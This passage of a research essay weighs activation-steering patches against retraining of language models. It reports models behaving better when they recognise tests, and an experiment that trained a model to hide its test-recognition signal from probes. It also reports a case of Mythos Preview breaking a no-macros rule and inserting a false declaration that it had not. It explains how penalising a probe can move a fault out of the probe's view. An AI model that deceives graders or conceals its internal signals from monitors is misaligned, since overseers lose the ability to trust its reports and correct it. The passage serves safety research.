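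The Claude results are therefore reasonable evidence that test awareness somewhat improves conduct on certain tests, most clearly for Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots. We can't infer from them how often the models misbehave in real use. The results also don't suggest that good conduct depends entirely on awareness. Even at its worst, the steered Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved slightly less often than the older Sonnet 4 without steering, which misbehaved about 11% of the time on the same honeypots.

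### Training can hide a signal too

Donnelly and colleagues built a model to show how training can remove a visible sign without removing what it indicates. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. The fine-tuned model did this, but it also discussed tests at length in its reasoning. The researchers used another model to delete those passages, then trained on the edited outputs, which still contained the symbol.

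On MMLU questions, the share of answers remarking that the prompt looked like a test question fell from 34.5% in the original Qwen model to 17.0%, while § appeared in 99.7% of answers. The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it, using ten probes, 22 readings from a method that translates activations into likely words, and a copy of the original model trained to answer questions about activations. None consistently did better than chance.

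The symbol is an imperfect record of recognition. It appeared in 14.8% of answers to real user conversations but only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench's harmful requests, where the original model had remarked on being evaluated 14.0% of the time. Donnelly and colleagues also designed the training to keep recognition while removing the remarks about it, so the experiment shows that this combination is possible but not that ordinary training produces it.

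Something similar may have happened without such a design. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6. Someone who tracked only the remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling. But the question itself could have prompted the recognition, so these results don't show how often Opus 4.6 recognised the tests at the time.

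#### Training against an internal signal

If a probe detects a fault in the activations, a developer could try to fix it by penalising the probe's output during training. However, this may lower the probe's reading without removing the fault.

Suppose an activation is (2, 0). A probe reads the first number, which a later layer uses to produce bad behaviour, and training penalises high readings. Training could change the activation to (0, 0), which would remove the signal. But it could also change it to (0, 2) and make the later layer use the second number instead. The reading would still fall to 0, but the behaviour would stay the same. The penalty rewards both solutions equally, so it gives no reason to expect the one that removes the signal.

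The developer also loses a warning sign. During training, Anthropic found a case where Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, used one anyway, and added a variable declaring that it had not. The model wrote nothing about deceiving a grader, but a tool that turns activations into short descriptions produced phrases about signalling to potential checkers. Anthropic did not test whether this internal state caused the deception. If training had penalised such descriptions, the tool might not have produced one the next time the model made a false declaration.

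Developers can try to remove the cause instead. After the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 without some kinds of data that it suspected of increasing test awareness, and did not penalise awareness directly. An early version of Opus 4.5 remarked on tests less often, but by the end of training the rate was about as high as in Sonnet 4.5. Steering against awareness still affected Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's, as described above.

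Penalising an internal signal during training could fix faults that never show in the output, which removing training data may miss. To know whether the penalty had worked, a developer would need a second way to detect the fault, one not used in training. Such a check is hard to rely on today because all three kinds of tool failed in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment.

A patch avoids this problem as long as the weights stay fixed, because no training is pushing the model to move the signal elsewhere. If the developer keeps training with the patch on and the training data favour the old behaviour, training could change the weights to cancel the shift, for example by adding a bias equal and opposite to the patch's vector.

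### Who can inspect a patch?

The simplest patch consists of a vector, a strength, and the layers where it acts. A developer can switch it off, run the same prompts through the unpatched model, and attribute any systematic difference to the patch. A developer who has kept the old weights can make the same comparison after fine-tuning, but it is harder to tell which of the many changed weights caused a particular difference.

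The comparison helps only if someone looks beyond the target behaviour. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that looks for other changes by comparing outputs with and without an intervention. It reports only differences that pass statistical tests, which limit the share of false discoveries. Without this correction, an auditor who checked 1,000 behaviours at the usual 5% threshold would find about 50 that seemed to have changed, even if none had.

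The developer can make these checks, but users usually can't and may not know a patch exists. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card announced new interventions against requests to help develop frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the announcement that these would "limit Claude's effectiveness". According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, the company planned to alter some queries and use steering without telling the user. After strong criticism, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours, and the system now visibly switches such requests to an older model.

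This patch restricted a use of the model rather than correcting a fault, so the developer was not using it to avoid a repair. But it is a documented plan to use steering in a commercial product, and it shows that a patch the developer can easily inspect may be invisible to everyone else. A user who received a poor answer would have had no way to tell whether the intervention or an ordinary mistake caused it.

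### Does a working patch delay retraining?

A patch can weaken a company's financial incentive to retrain a model. Suppose a fault costs the company $100,000 a month in complaints and lost customers, and retraining costs $500,000. Retraining would pay for itself in five months. If a patch removes 90% of the complaints and cuts the monthly cost to $10,000, retraining would take 50 months to pay for itself.

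Waiting would be sensible if complaints reflected all the harm, but a mistake if the remaining 10% included rare, serious failures or if the patch had stopped the complaints by making the fault harder to see. The argument about incentives is therefore strongest where the claim about symptoms also holds, and weaker where retraining needs little data, as it did for the model that OpenAI corrected with about 120 examples.

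In *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024), Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues defend patches by arguing that frequent retraining makes a product unstable for its users. Because people keep finding new jailbreaks but most requests cause no problem, the paper proposes steering only the requests that a classifier flags. On this view, delaying retraining is partly a benefit. A developer could still retrain, patching new faults as they appear and correcting them together in the next model.

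Nobody has shown how patches affect such decisions in practice. The Sonnet 4.5 intervention experiment is some evidence against the argument, because it led Anthropic to change its training data for Opus 4.5 in an attempt at repair. It doesn't refute the argument, because the intervention was a diagnostic and did not reduce the pressure from users. Comparing how long patched and unpatched faults of similar severity last across several releases would provide better evidence.

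### What would count as repair?

A low fault rate on the original test is not enough to show that the fault has been repaired, because a stored ITI vector can also produce one. A stronger case would include several kinds of evidence.

A corrected fault should not return when every patch and corrective prompt is removed, or when the model gets inputs unlike those used for the correction. If the fault is misconduct, these inputs should include situations that the model doesn't believe are tests. Separate counts of harmful answers, correct answers, unrelated answers and refusals should show that the fault itself has become rarer.

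The fault should also be no easier to bring back than in a comparable model that never had it. The comparison is needed because fine-tuning can make almost any model misbehave. Suppose it takes 200 bad examples to make the comparison model misbehave in 20% of its answers, but only 20 examples to do the same to the corrected model. Much of what produced the fault has probably survived in the corrected model, even if both models behaved perfectly before this fine-tuning. Researchers could run the same comparison with steering by measuring how strong a shift it takes to make each model misbehave.

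Finally, an internal measure that the developer did not use to make the correction should also show that the fault is gone. This is the hardest evidence to obtain, and a negative result means little unless the same measure can detect the fault in a model known to have it.

By these standards, OpenAI's retraining of the insecure-code model, described in the previous section, is a partial repair. It worked on the main test without any intervention at inference time, but the model still showed some misbehaviour on a broader set of tests.
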